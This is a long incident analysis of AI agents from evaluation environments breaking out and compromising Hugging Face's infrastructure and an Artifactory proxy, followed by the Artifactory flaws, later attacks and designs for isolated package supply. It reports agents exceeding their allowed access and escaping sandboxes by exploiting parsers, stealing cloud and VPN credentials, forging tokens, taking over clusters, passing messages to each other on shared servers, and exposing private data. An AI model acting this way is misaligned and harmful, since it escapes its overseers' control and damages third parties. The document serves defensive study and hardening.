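Hugging Face's workers checked remote addresses against an allowlist. According to Elastic, a security software company, this check had blocked earlier attempts to make a worker contact the cloud metadata service. But the code accepted references to local files without checking them, presumably because nobody expected a dataset to contain any. Nexus had a similar gap because it checked the first address but not the redirect.

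At 16:07 the same day, agents used a second flaw to run a command on a worker. The worker evaluated part of a dataset's settings as a template without limiting what the template could access. This template ran on Hugging Face's machine, while the same kind of dangerous template in a model file usually runs on the user's. Agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both flaws as ways to run code. The later report found that the first flaw only exposed files, which was still serious because the files held credentials that worked elsewhere.

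Isolating the parser, the code that reads a file and works out its structure, would have contained both flaws. Isolation means running the parser where there is nothing worth stealing. For a dataset preview, that could be a disposable virtual machine that receives one dataset, returns one result, and has no passwords or network connection. An attacker who exploited the parser would control a machine that was about to be deleted. Some datasets on the Hub point to files on other hosts, so a separate program would have to fetch those files first. Starting a new machine for each job would also cost money and delay previews.

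The scope of the workers' credentials was another boundary. One agent used a worker's credential to read rows from a private dataset unrelated to the worker's job. A preview worker needs access to the dataset it is processing, but Hugging Face could give it a short-lived credential for that dataset alone. An attacker who uploaded a malicious dataset would then get a credential that could read only their own upload.

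### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine in the cluster is a node. A program in a container shouldn't be able to control the node it runs on, and a program in one cluster shouldn't have permissions in another.

Once agents could run their own commands on a worker, they could contact the cloud metadata service without going through the allowlist. The temporary keys they got there let them pose as the node and request credentials for other programs. By that evening, they had full control of at least one node.

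Limited permissions did stop one agent, which was running GPT-5.6 Sol. It got a node's temporary keys through a different worker, but those keys only let it read information about that node and its own container. Kubernetes refused its requests to list other resources or read stored secrets. Agents running OpenAI's internal research model got further by taking over the identities of other programs, some of which had broader permissions.

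The agents gained the most access through a configuration mistake. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several clusters shared a connector whose account had full administrator rights because of a set-up error. Agents stole the account's credential at 22:43 on 11 July. noze says this one credential opened several internal clusters to administrator access. OpenAI reports only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and, in another, a container that could control its host machine. The reports may differ because noze describes what the credential allowed, while OpenAI describes what the agents did with it.

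Separate connectors with separate, limited credentials would have kept the theft to one cluster. Instead, agents ran a first command on one worker at 16:07 and had administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Measured from the first leaked credential at 04:38, it took them up to a day.

Two other stored secrets made the damage worse. One was a signing key, which let agents forge valid access tokens, as they later did on OpenAI's Artifactory server. They used a forged token to get the large private dataset that they later downloaded again through Artifactory. If a separate service had held the key and signed tokens on request, agents might have misused the service while they were inside, but they couldn't have stolen the key.

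The other secret was a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects staff and servers as if they were on one internal network. Agents used the key to add an outside machine to the VPN, which got them around the network restrictions on Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, the machine could reach 181 devices. The agents could not have used a VPN key that worked only for a known device.

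### What the agents reached

Agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases, source code and the company's internal messaging service. They also changed a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. Review kept the change from being merged or released, but it didn't protect the build server, because opening the request started an automated build that ran the agents' code.

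Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that agents accessed. According to a repost by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company stated that these held solutions to the ExploitGym and CyberGym benchmarks. Schneier quotes more cautious wording, in which the names and files only suggest a connection. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that no user data was taken, which is hard to reconcile with either version.

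"Five datasets" also covers only customer content, as Dubach points out. It leaves out the credentials, the internal code and the records of search queries that agents read from the dataset service.

OpenAI's August report adds details about private data. One agent read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, where other people could have seen them. Agents also uploaded a 16 MB private benchmark archive to a public dataset, but encrypted it first. OpenAI doesn't match these cases to Hugging Face's five datasets or report whether any outsider downloaded the exposed rows.

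### How Hugging Face checked for tampering

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications that users host on the Hub). It also found its published packages and container images clean. Millions of people download these files, so a hidden change to a popular model or to Hugging Face's own Python library could have done far more harm than the theft of benchmark answers.

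noze's summary gives the evidence behind several of these findings.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of published packages and container images | They matched the expected values | Whether the expected values were stored out of the agents' reach |
| Commits, branches and build settings in its source code | No unauthorised changes | What someone could learn from the copied code |
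| The dataset service's internal database | Agents read it but never wrote to it | Exactly which records they read |
| Network traffic records | No bulk extraction from the database | Whether small extracts left unnoticed |

The hash comparison is the strongest evidence. Agents did change a private repository, so Hugging Face's source-code finding must mean that no unauthorised change remained after someone closed the pull request and deleted its branch.

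Public models are harder to verify, because a commit made with a stolen user token looks like one made by the user. Investigators could search the Hub's commit history for changes made with the 14 tokens or from addresses the agents used, but could miss changes made with a token they didn't know about. Not every dataset on the Hub was "untouched", because agents used some public datasets to store stolen data and send commands to the workers.

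The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover from logs. Before attacking the Hub, the agents took over a customer's test application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as an outside base. During its response, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and compared them with its own.

OpenAI's records give some independent support. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its logs.

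That makes the link between the two incidents very strong, but it doesn't prove that either company found everything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's side with METR, which evaluates AI models. Three of their researchers spent a total of six unpaid days at OpenAI, mostly studying how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July. They weren't there to audit the damage at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists, but no independent forensic report had confirmed its findings when noze wrote its summary.

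### Why detection took a weekend

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. The company cut off their access on Monday, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC, almost 58 hours after a worker first returned credentials.

Hugging Face credits the discovery of the break-in to its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. But noze reports that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and that nobody had raised their priority, so the signals weren't connected in time. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection only after agents had reached the clusters.

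The number of actions made this harder. Agents carried out 7,677 on the Saturday, 44% of the total, and most of what they tried failed. A failed request to one server is usually too minor to escalate, and SANS reports that individual probes fell below the threshold for doing so.

As with the uploads to Artifactory, it would have been easier to watch for a few events that should never happen. For example, a worker process that prepares dataset previews has little reason to start a command line or search for passwords. Elastic, which sells software for this approach, recommends it and replayed the attack with mock data based on the public accounts. The demonstration is useful, but it doesn't show that Elastic's product would have caught the real attack.

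SANS also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and package registries that no legitimate program would use. They seem well suited to catching an attacker that tries thousands of paths, because even one attempt to use a decoy gives a clear warning. The SANS article shares an author with the post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released on 28 July with input from more than 50 security leaders.

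That post-mortem calls the breach the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack. The claim is debatable because Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig had announced an autonomous ransomware attack earlier the same month.

### Hosted AI models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse the logs because reading more than 17,000 events by hand would have taken days. It first sent them to leading models run by other companies. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

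The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them decode the agents' files and rebuild the timeline within hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

Decoding mattered for the repairs because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the rest would still have worked.

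Hugging Face doesn't treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards. A provider that accepted every claim to be investigating an attack would soon be helping attackers who made the same claim. Hugging Face and SANS both advise defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to switch models during an emergency. A small company may have neither, so it would need to prepare well in advance.

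The agents also left fragments of benchmark code on Hugging Face's systems that investigators couldn't distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. SANS reports that Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Some of the machines it replaced were probably healthy, but keeping them would have meant trusting them only because nobody could prove they were infected.

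### The repairs and what they cover

By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the two flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the credentials it knew agents had taken. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens. That advice was sensible even for users with no sign of a problem, because the company was still assessing the damage.

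Other changes deal with what an intruder can do after getting in. Hugging Face tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start, which should make it harder to create a container that controls its host. It also blocked containers from contacting the cloud metadata service, according to noze. Serious alerts now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

These changes will probably matter more than fixing the two flaws, because Hugging Face will keep adding features that read strangers' files, and some of those features will have flaws too. An attacker who exploits one will do much less damage if the worker can't get cloud keys or start a privileged container.

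noze goes further and argues that the attack turned on identities, not code, since a badly configured connector, a readable signing key and a VPN key made a compromise into a serious incident. That is right about the damage, but agents needed the dataset flaws to reach those secrets in the first place. Hugging Face's July report lists strict isolation, short-lived credentials and blocked metadata access among its priorities for defence, and the first of these is the hardest to add afterwards. The 16 July disclosure doesn't say whether the company has moved dataset processing onto machines that hold no secrets.

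Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have found. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, goes further, concluding that the best models without extra safeguards will find an exploit if one exists. Kubernetes denied the GPT-5.6 agent access, which shows that ordinary permissions can still stop a model on a particular path. But other agents kept looking for another path, so Hugging Face needed correct permissions on every worker and in every cluster.

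## From July 2026: Artifactory patches and attacks on unpatched servers

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the token flaw that OpenAI's agents had used to become Artifactory administrators. JFrog published 13 Artifactory flaws on 27 July and another 30 over the next month. By September, attackers were breaking into servers whose owners hadn't installed the fixes.

### Four batches of flaws

Four of the 13 flaws from July allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), including one each in the code for Terraform, Ansible and Cargo packages. Another five concern tokens or privileges, including CVE-2026-65616, which lets an ordinary user obtain a signed administrator token. The last four let users run code through package data, write files outside the intended folder, change Artifactory's internal records, or read secrets from another repository's builds.

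JFrog disclosed 25 more flaws on 12 August. Ten let people read information they had no permission to see, often the description of a private package. Seven let them change, delete or replace stored content, and six concern logins, tokens or privileges. The other two are a deserialization flaw and a fault that left private encryption keys in readable files. Attackers could exploit seven of the 25 without an account, though most of these work only under particular conditions.

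The batch of 25 August contained two more SSRF flaws and two missing permission checks. Three days later, JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, the only one of the 43 that it rated critical.

| Published | Flaws | JFrog's severity ratings | Fixed version in the newest release line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 | 8 high, 5 medium | 7.161.15 |
| 12 August | 25 | 7 high, 17 medium, 1 low | 7.161.16 |
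| 25 August | 4 | 2 high, 1 medium, 1 low | 7.161.19 |
| 28 August | 1 | 1 critical | 7.161.20 |

A company on the newest release line therefore had to upgrade four times in 32 days to keep up. Every build may depend on this server, so careful administrators test each new version and schedule the restart. Some probably installed the July version and put off the next two.

### Worse software or more searching

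JFrog had published only 19 Artifactory flaws between December 2021 and the end of 2025. The version numbers suggest that the increase came mostly from more searching for flaws rather than a recent drop in quality. For about 35 of the 43 new flaws, JFrog gives no first affected version, which implies that they were already present in old releases, although JFrog may not have checked how far back each one goes. Three flaws affect only the newest release line, so JFrog was still introducing new ones.

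JFrog's list had no new entries between 28 August and 22 November. This also suggests that a concentrated search for vulnerabilities had ended, although such a gap is weak evidence, as the lack of advisories in 2025 showed.

Someone other than OpenAI probably found at least one of the 13 flaws, although JFrog (2026) may have given the impression that OpenAI found them all by publishing a post about their work together on zero-day findings the same day as the July advisories. According to the CVE Program's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026), JFrog reserved the number for one of the flaws, CVE-2026-42016, on 23 April, more than ten weeks before OpenAI's report. JFrog doesn't name a finder for any of the 43, so its advisories don't show how many OpenAI found.

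*JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Oligo reported on 25 June, a day before OpenAI's agents became administrators. Both flaws came from trusting something a client could control.

CVE-2026-69106 let any client set the web address that Artifactory treated as its own, which only the company's routing server should be able to set. Artifactory wrote that address into the package lists it generated and cached, so later users could receive lists with links to an attacker's server. A company can prevent this by having its routing server overwrite any address the client supplies. JFrog published the flaw 48 days after Oligo's report.

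The other flaw, CVE-2026-65922, let Artifactory's copy and move functions write to a folder of internal records that ordinary uploads couldn't reach. Artifactory trusted everything in that folder, including signing keys for npm packages. The copy function had also lacked a proper permission check in a 2021 flaw. JFrog fixed that flaw but evidently still left each function to do its own checks.

### How moderate flaws combine

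A severity score rates each flaw in isolation. The medium-rated CVE-2026-66018, for example, let someone who could read build records see settings from another repository, possibly including passwords. On its own, the flaw leaks information, but if one of those passwords belongs to an account that can upload packages, whoever reads it can replace software that the whole company installs.

Scores also drop when an attack requires an account, which makes sense only if accounts are hard to get. CVE-2026-42018 could give an outsider an internal token for the "anonymous" account, even if the administrator had turned off anonymous access. CVE-2026-42016 let a user gain rights because Artifactory checked who had issued a token but not what it permitted. Together, two flaws like these can be nearly as bad as a critical one.

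Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* reports that attackers chained these two flaws with CVE-2026-82329 to get past the login and gain administrative control, but Wiz's short summary doesn't give the order. CVE-2026-82329 provides administrator rights by itself, so the other two were presumably most useful on servers where the owner had already closed that flaw.

By mid-September, four of the Artifactory flaws were on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The scores for the two token flaws come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) and *CVE-2026-42018* (2026).

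| Flaw | What it allows | Score out of 10 | JFrog published it | On the US list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-66384 | Writing outside the intended cache location | 5.3 | 12 August | By 28 August |
| CVE-2026-82329 | Becoming administrator without an account | 9.8 | 28 August | 2 September |
| CVE-2026-42016 | Gaining rights with a token Artifactory doesn't fully check | 8.1 | 27 July | 11 September |
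| CVE-2026-42018 | Getting an internal token without an account | 7.5 | 12 August | 11 September |

CISA added the lowest-rated of the four flaws to its list first. OpenAI's agents had used it to substitute a container image in the cache. The Stack calls it the critical flaw that let the agents escape, but JFrog rates it medium and OpenAI connects it only with the image substitution. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 10 September to fix it. The deadline for the Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents had also used was 30 August.

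A company that acted only on critical ratings would have ignored JFrog's first three batches, which contained three of the four flaws on the list.

### From disclosure to mass attack in four days

JFrog's advisory for CVE-2026-82329 describes a flaw in Artifactory's identity checks that could let an outsider become an administrator under the default configuration. JFrog released fixed versions with the advisory on Friday 28 August. For customers who couldn't upgrade quickly, the advisory explains how to change the settings and restart the server so that it accepts only the customer's own keys when other services register with it. The advisory doesn't say who found the flaw.

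Fastly, which carries web traffic for many companies and sells a filter against this attack, counted attempts across its network.

| Date | Attempts | Who was behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | None | |
| 29 and 30 August | Single digits | Unknown |
| 31 August | About 75,000 | Security companies and researchers sent about 73,000 |
| 1 September | Just over 171,000 | Mostly attackers, after someone published working attack code |
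| 2 September | About 406,000 | Mostly attackers |

These are attempts, not break-ins. Many came from rented servers that each tried thousands of addresses without checking whether Artifactory was running there. Fastly also saw a smaller group that sent far fewer requests and seemed to understand the flaw well. That group probably deserves more concern, but it barely shows up in a count of requests.

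The security company watchTowr had set up decoy Artifactory servers. According to The Stack, attackers created administrator tokens on them, then listed the users, groups, stored credentials and connected servers. An intruder would need that information to move from the proxy into a company's other systems. SC Media dates watchTowr's first report to early on 1 September, while Fastly's figures include about 2,000 attempts from other sources the day before.

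### The breach at OpenInfra Europe

One real break-in happened on 31 August, when nearly all the traffic Fastly saw came from researchers. OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for running data centres, let people download artifacts from its own Artifactory server. Zorz (2026), in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, reports that attackers used CVE-2026-82329 to become administrators of that server three days after JFrog released the fix.

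OpenInfra Europe discovered the breach on 15 September, after the server denied access to a legitimate user. By then, the attackers had been administrators for up to 15 days. OpenAI's staff had also found the intruders on their server indirectly, when Artifactory stopped working. In both cases, an unexpected administrator account or token would have been a much earlier sign.

OpenInfra Europe isolated the server and told anyone who had downloaded artifacts from it between 28 August and 15 September to stop using them, remove them from their build systems and treat them as potentially compromised. The warning presumably covered downloads from 28 August because OpenInfra Europe couldn't be sure the known intrusion was the first. The warning doesn't mean that the attackers altered any file. At the end of September, OpenInfra Europe still hadn't determined the full extent of the breach.

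The warning covers 19 days of downloads. Upgrading over the weekend of 29 and 30 August would have fixed the flaw before the attackers arrived, but a small organisation would have had to notice an advisory published on a Friday and find someone to act on it before Monday.

### Why a patch doesn't remove an intruder

A patch fixes the flaw that let an intruder in, but it doesn't affect anything the intruder has already created, changed or copied. Suppose a company's server is exposed from 28 August, an attacker creates an administrator token with no expiry date on 1 September, and the company upgrades on 4 September. The token still works on 5 September because the fixed version can't detect that the attacker used the old flaw to obtain it.

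Fastly therefore advises owners of exposed servers to assume a break-in until they can show otherwise. Checking takes considerable work, and most owners will probably find nothing. But a clean log on the server itself proves little, because anyone with administrator access can delete entries. Logs that the server had already sent to another machine are better evidence.

The recovery work is similar whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent:

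1. Disconnect the server and copy its storage and logs before changing anything, since a rebuild destroys evidence.
2. Install a fixed version, preferably on a new machine, in case the intruder changed the old one.
3. Replace the keys that Artifactory uses to sign tokens and to recognise its own services, and then revoke the existing tokens. In the reverse order, an intruder who holds an old key could create a new token after the owner has revoked the others.
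4. Look for accounts, repositories, plugins and settings that nobody can explain, and remove them.
5. Replace the passwords and tokens stored on the proxy for upstreams and build systems. The owner has to cancel the old ones at those other services, because deleting them from the proxy doesn't stop a thief from using copies.
6. Check the stored artifacts against hashes from somewhere else.
7. Warn everyone who may have installed an altered file.

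Fastly recommends revoking tokens issued since 28 August. Revoking all tokens is safer, because someone may have known about the flaw before JFrog published it, but every build that relies on a stored token will break until it gets a new one.

The sixth step is much easier for public packages than for private ones. The owner can empty the cache and let the proxy download everything again, or compare each file with a hash obtained directly from PyPI or npm. For a company's own packages, the proxy may hold the only copy. The proxy's own hashes aren't enough to verify these packages, since an intruder with administrator rights could have changed both a file and its hash. Independent hashes may exist in lockfiles, provenance attestations, build logs or a backup from before 28 August. A company with none of these has to rebuild its packages from source.

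The last step depends on knowing who downloaded what. A company can search its proxy's log, but a public server's log may not contain names. OpenInfra Europe posted its notice on its homepage, where visitors could see it but an automated build that downloads the same artifact every night would not. Machines that installed an altered package also need their own investigation, because cleaning the proxy doesn't affect them.

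### Official warnings and deadlines

Government agencies issued warnings quickly, but only after the attacks had begun. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans JFrog Artifactory*, a notice from the French government's cybersecurity agency, is dated 1 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) appeared the same day and already mentioned reports of exploitation. CISA added the flaw to its list on 2 September, when Fastly's count peaked. The list helps companies decide which fixes to install first, but a company that waited for this entry would have started patching during the attacks.

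CISA (2026) changed its patching rules for US federal agencies on 10 June. Agencies now prioritize patches by whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. In some cases, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they applied the patch. According to Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched systems, agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and carry out that check.

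CISA expected AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that CISA also connected the new rules with the growing number of flaws people find with AI. The Artifactory patches and attacks that summer are consistent with both concerns, although no public account shows that attackers used AI to exploit CVE-2026-82329.

A three-day deadline is demanding for most companies, but it might not have prevented the break-in at OpenInfra Europe. The deadline would have expired on 31 August, the day of the break-in, if counted from JFrog's advisory, or on 5 September if counted from the entry on CISA's list. The requirement to look for an earlier break-in would have helped more, because it might have uncovered the intruders ten days sooner.

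Other companies took longer. *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) reported in mid-September that attackers were exploiting flaws for which patches had been available for weeks, and Wiz considered companies slow to install them. A seven-day waiting period works well against hijacked packages, but it would delay patches further if a company also applied it to updates of the proxy. Under that rule, the company could not have installed the version that fixed CVE-2026-82329 until 4 September.

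The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. That date came 11 days after the first reported attacks on CVE-2026-82329. Such reports could help authorities warn other companies earlier, but server owners still have to install the fix.

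### Cloud and self-hosted servers

JFrog had already protected the affected servers in its cloud when it published each of the 43 flaws, so its cloud customers didn't have to do anything. Companies that host Artifactory themselves learned about the flaws at the same time as attackers, who could compare the old and new versions to see what JFrog had changed.

Cloud customers have to trust JFrog's account, however. JFrog didn't say in its advisories when it fixed its cloud servers or whether anyone had exploited a flaw there first. Some cloud customers also run an Artifactory server on their own premises. When JFrog fixed the cache-poisoning flaw of 2024, it told those customers to upgrade that server themselves.

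Self-hosting customers can also upgrade and remain exposed. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329 in six release lines, but its advisories list fixes for many of the other flaws only in newer lines. A company on the 7.125 line that installed 7.125.20 fixed CVE-2026-82329 and CVE-2026-42018. It remained vulnerable to CVE-2026-42016, which attackers were using, and to CVE-2026-65616, which OpenAI's agents had probably used in June. Version 7.133.29 fixes CVE-2026-42016 but not CVE-2026-65616. Of the versions JFrog released for CVE-2026-82329, only 7.146.38 and 7.161.20 fix all four. JFrog may have fixed the other flaws in older lines without listing the fixes, but administrators can't rely on that.

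Customers who routinely installed new versions were protected from CVE-2026-42016 before they knew about it. JFrog fixed that flaw in version 7.133.11, but didn't fix most of the other July flaws in the 7.133 line until 7.133.27. Customers who waited for an advisory had no reason to hurry until 27 July.

Keeping the server off the public internet gives its owner more time to patch, because mass scanning can't reach it. The Stack expects most organisations with mature security to have done this already. A company that distributes software to the public can put copies of its releases on a separate download server and keep Artifactory private.

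An organisation that cuts its systems off from the internet can't use JFrog's cloud from those systems, so it has to install these fixes itself. It has to do so promptly because clients inside the network can still exploit the flaws.

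## From July 2026: Supplying packages to isolated systems without internet access

In July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers, which closed the route its models had used to reach the internet. But code written by those models still needed packages, as does almost any software on an isolated network. The network's owner has to supply those packages without giving the machines internet access.

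### Five ways to supply packages

In the simplest design, each machine contacts PyPI or Hugging Face directly. A live proxy, such as OpenAI's Artifactory server, can instead make those connections for the machines. A more cautious owner puts the proxy behind a separate firewall with a destination allowlist, so that the proxy can contact only approved registries.

With a read-only store, a separate machine called an importer downloads approved packages and copies them to the store, which has no internet connection. The isolated machines can read from the store but can't contact the importer. In the strictest design, machines can't install anything and have only the software in their container image.

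In the table, a hostile client is a machine running an attacker's code or an AI model that is looking for a way out.

| Design | If the client is hostile | If the proxy or store is compromised | If the upstream serves malware | Work and freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | It can contact any site | There is no proxy to compromise | The client installs it and it can send data anywhere | Least work, newest releases |
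| Live proxy | It can reach the internet by exploiting the proxy | The intruder has internet access and can alter every client's packages | The proxy caches it and passes it on | Frequent patching, newest releases |
| Live proxy behind an independent allowlist | It can reach only approved registries, but can attack those | The intruder can alter packages and contact approved registries | The proxy caches it and passes it on | Patching and upkeep of the list, newest releases |
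| Read-only store with a separate importer | It can attack the store but finds no route out | The intruder can alter packages but has no internet access | It gets in only if the importer's checks miss it, and it can't send data out | Review of each import, releases days or weeks old |
| No package access | It has no package server to attack | There is no proxy to compromise | It gets in only through the container image | A new image for every change, oldest releases |

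OpenAI's published tests cover its own environment and don't compare these designs, so the table rests on how each design works.

A hostile client can attack a live proxy, which is also connected to the internet, even if an allowlist narrows that connection. A read-only store avoids this combination because no single machine is connected to both the clients and the internet.

The store loses this advantage if the importer automatically fetches whatever a client requests. The store is then a live proxy with a delay, and a hostile client can send information out in its requests. Keirstead suggests that agents ask people or other agents outside for packages, so there must be a limit on what a request may contain. A package name and version should be enough, and the importer can check the name against a saved list of PyPI's projects before contacting PyPI.

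If a system has no package access, its packages have to be added when someone builds the container image, so the image needs the same checks. This works well for a test with a fixed list of packages, but badly for an agent that turns out to need another library halfway through a task.

### What a destination allowlist can block

PyPI has separate hosts for its index, its files and its uploads. A firewall that permits only the index and file hosts lets a proxy download packages but would block an upload like the one Claude Mythos 5 made in July.

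Hugging Face is harder to restrict because users download from the Hub and publish to it through the same host. To permit only downloads, the firewall would have to decrypt and inspect each request, which would make it another complicated server that could have flaws. Some registries also share IP addresses with unrelated sites on the same delivery network, so a rule based only on those addresses would also allow traffic to those sites.

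An approved registry can also hold an attacker's files. If OpenAI had approved the public artifact service where agents stored their substitute container image, an allowlist of hosts would have let Artifactory fetch that image.

A shorter allowlist gives attackers fewer targets. Chaser Systems' *the curious incidents with dns in the sandbox at escape time* recommends separate, narrow allowlists for building an environment and for running it. A job that builds a test environment needs PyPI, but the test usually doesn't once the packages are installed.

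### A test that needs 40 packages and one model

Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well an AI agent can analyse medical images. The test's own code uses nine Python packages, which depend on 31 others, and the agent also needs an image-recognition model from Hugging Face.

1. An engineer runs a resolver, a program that works out which package versions fit together. She sets it to the operating system, processor and Python version of the isolated machines, because her laptop may need different files. The resulting lockfile lists 40 exact versions with their hashes. For the model, she records the full commit identifier.
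2. An importer in a separate network zone downloads the 40 packages and the model. It accepts only prebuilt packages, because building one from source can run a set-up script. It holds no passwords for other systems, and the laboratory deletes it after the import.
3. The importer checks each package against the hash in the lockfile and verifies provenance attestations where they exist. It also records a hash for each of the model's files.
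4. The importer scans everything, compares the packages with a feed of known malware, and refuses any release less than seven days old. It accepts the model only in safetensors format.
5. A second engineer approves the list. The importer then copies the files to the store with a credential that can add files but can't replace or delete them.
6. The store serves the files on a network with no outbound route. The test machines' copy of pip looks only in the store and requires the recorded hashes.
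7. Before the test starts, an engineer installs everything on a clean machine. She confirms that connections to outside addresses fail, that uploads to the store fail, and that a request for a package not on the list returns "not found".

The lockfile's hashes and the packages both came from PyPI, so a match in step 3 shows only that the files didn't change between the two steps. Attestations give better evidence of origin, but at PyPI's 2025 rate only about seven of the 40 packages would have one. Popular packages may be more likely to have them.

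Because the list is so short, a sensitive scanner that wrongly flags 10% of harmless packages would produce about four false alarms, which an analyst could investigate by hand.

The store can be an ordinary web server, because a Python package index consists of pages and files. Many of the flaws in Artifactory and Nexus came from code for contacting upstreams, unpacking archives or issuing tokens, and a web server needs none of that code to serve all 40 packages. The packages take up less than 4 GiB at PyPI's usual limit of 100 MiB per file, although some machine-learning libraries have exemptions and are much larger.

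The main burden is keeping the store up to date. If the laboratory imports once a month and requires releases to be at least seven days old, a new release reaches the store between 7 and 37 days after publication. If ten of the 40 packages change each month and each takes ten minutes to review, one test requires 100 minutes of work a month. Fifty tests with no packages in common would take about 83 hours a month, but most tests share common libraries, so a shared store should need far less.

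An AI laboratory with thousands of varied tests might instead copy a large part of PyPI into the store. Some malware would come with it. That matters less on a network designed to contain a hostile client than on a company's build servers, where malware could alter the software that customers receive.

### What can still go wrong

A malicious package that passes every check will run inside the isolated network. It can't send stolen data out by itself, but it can falsify the test's results, and someone will eventually carry those results out. Engineers should treat logs, saved models and other output files as untrusted when opening them elsewhere.

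The importer is also a target, as Hugging Face's dataset workers were, because its scanners read files written by strangers, so the importer in the example holds no other passwords and exists only for one import.

A package missing from the store can also create a security problem, because an agent that needs it may look for another way to get it. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for each other on Artifactory. OpenAI considers the difficult tasks a significant reason why agents probed their environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. For a test that uses packages, this means solving it at least once with only the files in the store.

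The store is also rarely the only server isolated machines can contact. They may need services that look up internal addresses, check logins, and collect logs and measurements. If any of these services has internet access, a hostile client can attack it the way OpenAI's agents attacked Artifactory.

### Hardening a proxy that has to stay

Many companies can't list the packages they need in advance, so they will keep a live proxy. They can still make it much less useful to an intruder by removing whatever a package installer doesn't need.

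Each build or test run should have its own read-only credential that expires when the run ends. Agents then can't use it to leave messages for each other, as they did with OpenAI's shared credential, and responders can cut off one run without affecting the others.

Blocking uploads doesn't prevent every write, because a live proxy stores a new file whenever a client requests something that isn't in the cache. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but agents still found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. A company can fill the cache with a separate job and then set the proxy's remote repositories to offline. The proxy is then nearly read-only, but the server still needs a firewall to block any outbound access that a flaw might allow.

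Support for unused package formats is another unnecessary risk. The agents' second takeover of Artifactory used its code for Ruby packages, which a team that works only in Python doesn't need. Deleting the Ruby repositories may leave their code running, so a separate web server in front of the proxy should pass on only the kinds of requests pip makes. That server can also block the login and token features, including the token renewal that agents exploited in June.

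Administrators should use a separate network connection that clients can't reach. They should also turn off plugins in a way that an administrator account on the proxy can't reverse, for example by making the plugin folder read-only at the operating-system level.

The firewall should have its own administrators, and the proxy shouldn't hold any credential that can change the firewall's rules. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. These load balancers may have exposed part of the container system to outsiders. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new outbound paths.

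The proxy should send its logs immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the proxy delete old ones.

### Testing whether the boundary holds

A company may believe a network is isolated when it isn't. This happened in the Claude Mythos 5 case, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Trying once to open an outside website from the test environment would have revealed the mistake.

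Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. Partners should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the environment, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test runs under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.

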